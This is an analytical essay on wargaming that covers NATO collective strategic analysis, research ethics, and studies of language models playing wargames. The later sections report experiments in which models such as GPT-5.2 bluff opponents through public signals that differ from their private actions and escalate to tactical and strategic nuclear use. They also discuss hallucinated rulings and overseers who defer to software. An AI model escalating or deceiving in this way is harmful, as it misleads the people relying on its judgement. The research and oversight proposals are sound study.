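Koster and Barzashka's proposal for NATO was more ambitious. In 2020 the alliance was still working from its 2010 Strategic Concept, its main statement of threats and responses. Members avoided reopening the document because they disagreed about the threats. NATO had appointed ten people to reflect on its future, but their report would represent their private views rather than those of the thirty member governments. Koster and Barzashka wanted "collective strategic analysis" as an intermediate step before negotiations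 began.

In one version, the organisers would present a crisis with Russia that fell short of war. Each ally would set out its aims and possible actions, and officials and experts would work through the consequences of acting and of doing nothing. The organisers would then repeat the game with different people and scenarios to find out when the allies' aims were likely to clash. Outsiders had to be able to check how the conclusions followed from the premises.

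Part of the purpose was to control escalation. Koster and Barzashka warned that the allies would face hard dilemmas if Russia prepared a limited nuclear strike to rescue a failed conventional attack. The allies would be better off discovering a disagreement about this in a game than during the attack. Koster and Barzashka also thought that countering Russian aims in every circumstance might be counterproductive, since the two sides would share some interests even in war. The most obvious is avoiding a nuclear exchange.

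Openness could cause two problems, however. A record of when each ally would hesitate to fight would be extremely useful to Moscow, and officials who know that others will read it may repeat their government's line. A classified game would avoid the first problem but make outside review much harder. Koster and Barzashka admitted that their process would not remove all differences among allies, but they did not address these problems with openness.

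NATO Defense College's *NDC Policy Brief No.09/21 on ‘Net assessment’* (2021) cites their article and the report of NATO's reflection group among calls for the alliance to expand its net assessment.

### Integrity and ethics

Wargamers need rules of conduct if governments are going to rely on their games. At the Connections conference in the United States in June 2021, Barzashka and David Banks proposed applying the established principles of academic integrity and ethics to wargaming. Barzashka, who covered research, said wargamers had to understand these principles, put them into practice and take "action when behaviours fall short", according to King's College London. Banks covered teaching, and was setting up a master's module in wargame design and analysis with a colleague, Aggie Hirst.

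The last of Barzashka's requirements is probably the hardest. A university can investigate a researcher who invents survey data, but it is less clear who would investigate an umpire who steered a private game towards the result the sponsor wanted, especially if nobody else may see the records. Barzashka also called for more places to publish, which would help a little because reviewers could ask for the rules and the data.

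In Schneider and colleagues' study, for example, players gave written consent, could stop at any time and could refuse to answer questions. The researchers kept the data confidential and collected nothing that identified a player. They also published a guide for the people running the game, so that others could see how the game worked.

Consent is harder when a game is meant to be upsetting. The social scientists' games at RAND affected some players long afterwards, because they had felt the gravity of decisions that would have killed millions of people. That emotional force may explain why these players showed more restraint than the mathematicians, and so why their games were better evidence. Researchers who remove it to protect players may learn less about how people would act in a real crisis.

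## Combining AI with human players in wargames

In December 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT, Barzashka published two articles on AI in wargames. One, for the journal of the Royal United Services Institute, was about what AI could add to a game. The other, for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, was about the oversight such games would need.

### The case for selective integration

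In *Seeking Strategic Advantage* (2023), Barzashka considered whether AI could replace wargames played by people. According to the abstract, she also explored "selective human-machine integration" to get the best of both. She seems to have taken replacement seriously, since RUSI's *Editor's Note* describes her as asking whether generative AI might enhance wargaming or perhaps replace it. In the same issue, Patrick Hinton argued that military planning, including wargaming, remains essentially human, even though AI aids are useful.

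According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' summary of her reasoning in the second article, combining AI with human players could help a country deter or win a war, but "ethical standards, accountability, and oversight are needed to reap these benefits". On this view, a government that skipped oversight to save time might lose those benefits.

The weaknesses she had in mind seem to include bias and hallucination, a language model's tendency to state invented things as fact. In the RUSI article, she cites research on hallucination and a news report that Amazon had scrapped a "sexist" AI tool. Either fault could spoil a wargame. To give two hypothetical examples, an AI umpire might make up a treaty clause between turns, or an AI playing Iran's leader might repeat what American newspapers assume about Iran.

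Selective integration is also a convenient position for someone who runs a wargaming technology company, though that doesn't make it wrong.

### Which jobs suit a machine

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, have since described in some detail how AI and people could divide the work of a wargame. They see the most immediate use for AI in design. A language model can draft a scenario, prepare answers to questions that players are likely to ask, and look for contradictions that would lead players to dispute it. During the game, the model can help a team think through an adversary's likely responses. Afterwards, it can search hundreds of pages of notes for moments when players' stated reasons didn't match their decisions, for human analysts to interpret.

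In CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, Benjamin Jensen and two co-authors go further and propose letting models play. They say a typical American government game costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. It is also hard to get a serving general for a day, and much harder to get a Russian with government connections. A model trained on suitable data could play these roles, so that academics, civil servants and concerned citizens could run their own games. Barzashka and her colleagues at King's had also wanted to open the field to more people.

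Jensen's group also rightly points out that designers tend to build worst-case scenarios, in which every course of action leads to war, because a single scenario takes so much work. If scenarios took less work, designers could vary the starting conditions and see whether the players' decisions changed.

Adjudication is more contentious, partly because players find software harder to challenge than a human umpire. Drawing on their experience of running games at the US Naval War College, Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025) warn in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* that people often accept a computer model's ruling because it comes with a probability and a chart. Compton and colleagues call this false precision, because the probability may depend on guesses about weapons never used in war. They also worry that players will try to outguess the software instead of their opponents, and that commanders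 will then change real war plans to beat an artificial enemy.

They would instead simulate common engagements before the game and have experts agree on tables of probabilities for the umpires to consult. They would also use software to calculate which sensors can detect which ships, because that is mostly physics.

The NATO Joint Warfare Centre tested several of these jobs in its November 2025 experiment, *Frontlines of Rasputitsa*. In the first phase, AI played a complete game without people. It produced a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. In the second phase, AI helped human players, and was good at teaching the rules but worse at applying them accurately. It followed the rules much better after the organisers put them into a structured format.

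The centre's announcement gives no error rates, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. The first phase still shows that adjudication needs checking, because a broken rule is easy to miss in a fluent account of a battle. One remedy is to let ordinary code decide whether a move is legal and use the language model to explain what happened.

### Experts against language models

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had experts and language models play the same game separately. The 107 experts, in 21 teams, played advisers to the US president in a fictional crisis set in 2026. Many small Chinese militia boats were close to an American carrier group near Taiwan. The teams first recommended when the Americans should fire and whether to let a new AI weapon fire automatically. Whatever they recommended, the weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties,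 and the teams had to plan a response.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each played 80 games in every configuration, usually by simulating a discussion among six advisers. GPT-3.5's choices were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' on 13 of the 21 possible actions over the two moves, and GPT-4's were on 8.

This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because there were only 21 human teams. For an action that about half the teams chose, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 24 percentage points:

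1.96 × √(0.25/21 + 0.25/80) ≈ 0.24.

So a model could choose an action much more often than the experts and still count as a match.

The clearer differences were in how the models reached their decisions. The simulated advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when told to debate, which Lamparth and colleagues called a "farcical harmony". Describing every adviser as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the choices. This is a serious problem for anyone using models to stand in for particular people. An analyst comparing a hawkish cabinet with a cautious one would have got much the same answer for both.

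The results also depended on whether the researchers had the models simulate a discussion or simply state a decision, a setting with no real counterpart in the human game. Simulating a discussion made the models' choices more aggressive, and so closer to the experts', but it also increased the total number of actions they chose, which widened the gap with the experts.

These models are now several generations old, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. The design is still good because it gives people and models the same problem and compares their answers.

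### Models as nuclear leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models but no human players. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played each other six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and the action could differ, so a model could bluff. The models chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only the side responsible knew it was unintended.

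At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. These are the results against other models:

| | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
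|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, and its opponents learned to exploit its restraint, but it used them in every game that had a deadline. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack just before time ran out. An accident escalated that attack into all-out war, and the same thing happened in another of its games. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war deliberately, which it did once.

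If deadlines made no difference, the chance that all six of GPT-5.2's wins would fall in the deadline games would be only about 3%. This suggests that deadlines mattered, but only particular scenarios had them, and Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios' other features.

The lack of human players is a bigger limitation. Nobody knows how often experts would have used nuclear weapons in the same game, so we can't conclude from the 95% figure that models are more warlike than people. Lamparth and colleagues give some reason to suspect it, noting that early American attempts to replace players with computer models also led to more nuclear use. Payne thinks models could eventually play thousands of games to explore crises, but only if researchers first calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

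### Where the escalation comes from

Panda and Reddie argue that games of this kind provide data on language models but little evidence about human leaders. They think the escalation probably comes from the models' training data. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are full of threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on rivals believing it. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts never reach a training set.

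League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that the game itself may be responsible for escalation by AI players. The analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. At first the players set their own goals and avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Then League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players began using nuclear weapons.

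League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't determine the cause. Their players also described their moves freely, while Payne's players chose from a menu, so the goal wasn't the only difference between the studies.

*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) offers some support for attributing AI players' behaviour to the design of the game. In 54 matches between 15 models, a rush to nuclear weapons was the dominant strategy, and usually only one side launched. Ricci attributes this largely to the rules, under which both sides chose in secret and at the same time, rather than to a failure to understand deterrence.

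But the rules can't be the whole explanation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports large differences between models, with Llama 3.1 8B escalating far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Payne's results also suggest that models differ. In a scenario about defending an ally, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats in a 16-turn game. The scenario was the same, so the difference must have come from the models or from chance.

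League and Dawson propose a fairly cheap experiment to separate the causes. Researchers would keep one model and one scenario fixed and vary whether the game sets a goal and whether players choose from a menu. They could run the four resulting versions a few hundred times in total. Since the training data would be the same, any consistent difference would come from the game. Repeating the experiment with other models would show how much depends on the model. A human control group would also be valuable, because people may also become more aggressive when given a goal.

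In the meantime, anyone using AI players should interpret the results in light of how those players' goals are worded. If an analyst tells a model to win a dispute and it escalates, the escalation may be mostly due to the instruction.

### What has changed since 2023

Some of the practical objections to AI players are weaker than they were. Barzashka cited *AI and Wargaming* (2020), a study for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. It put the cost of one training run for a leading chess and Go system at more than $250,000, and the cost of mastering the video game StarCraft II at several million. Language models can now play a new game from a written description. League and Dawson say that AI players can play hundreds of games in hours, while human players would take months to play dozens.

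Models have also become much better at strategy. The models in Payne's study could deceive opponents, remember betrayals and form distinct views of their rivals, so the claim that AI can't sustain a long strategic contest is no longer plausible. Lamparth and colleagues expected better models to hold less farcical discussions. Payne's study doesn't test this directly, because each model played a single leader rather than a team of advisers.

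It is less clear that reliability has improved. League and Dawson still list hallucination as a problem, especially in long games. In their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened, apparently because the model was reproducing the historical record.

The argument based on a game's purpose has held up much better. Ellison and Shepherd (2025), in *Might wargaming be another instance where “Anything you can do, AI can do better”?*, describe wargames as immersive thought experiments for human players. They argue that AI can only have a supporting role if the aim is to assess or improve how people decide. Greater capability may even make a model a worse substitute for a human player, because a model that never panics is a poor guide to how a panicking general would decide.

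As with the RAND mathematicians' game, more repetition doesn't solve this. If a model's results differ from people's by an average of b, and single games vary with standard deviation σ, then the expected squared error after n games is

b² + σ²/n.

Running more games reduces sampling error but not the model's bias. Suppose experts would use nuclear weapons in 20% of games and a model does so in 60%. After 1,000 games, the analyst's estimate will be about 60%, give or take 3 points, which is still 40 points too high. League and Dawson compare this to repeatedly weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

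Yet a model's capability can matter, depending on the purpose of the game. A model that accurately imitated particular officials could replace some analytical games, though it couldn't replace an officer's own learning in a training game. Researchers would need games with human players to show that the imitation was accurate, and for decisions about nuclear war they have almost nothing else to check it against.

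The purpose of wargames might also change. League and Dawson expect teams of people and AI to make future decisions, in which case a realistic game would have to include both. They want to study the reasoning of any decision-maker, human or not. Their approach fits the European Leadership Network's proposal for games on how AI advice affects real people, and it includes AI in the game without treating it as a substitute for a human player.

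### Who checks an AI-assisted game

Some oversight already applies to these games. A university ethics board approved Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, and the experts gave informed consent. Barzashka cited a general policy on responsible military AI that the UK Ministry of Defence has had since 2022.

An ethics board of this kind mainly protects the players. Payne says model-only games have the advantage of avoiding the constraints of research on human subjects. But this also removes an opportunity for outside review, even though these games can still influence a war plan.

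CSIS reports that the US Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the American armed services had no standard education or qualifications for wargamers. ARI, an American policy group, describes a shortage of people with AI skills across the military. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of AI in Wargaming*, Tollast argues that using AI well will require significant investment in human capabilities. Research on the subject now includes *Effective and responsible use of large language models in strategic wargaming* (2026).

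Jensen and his co-authors propose that organisers keep an inventory of their prompts, label their data and test where the reasoning behind decisions fails. These steps would add some practical detail to the principles of research integrity that Barzashka and Banks proposed in 2021. Organisers should probably also record the exact model version, since a supplier can change a model during a study.

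Records alone don't settle whether responsibility for a bad ruling lies with the designer, the ministry that paid for the game or the company that built the model. The simplest answer is to have a named human umpire approve every ruling. But if Compton and colleagues are right about how readily people defer to computers, the umpire may approve nearly everything. Organisers could test this by including a few deliberately wrong rulings in a trial run and counting how many the umpire catches.
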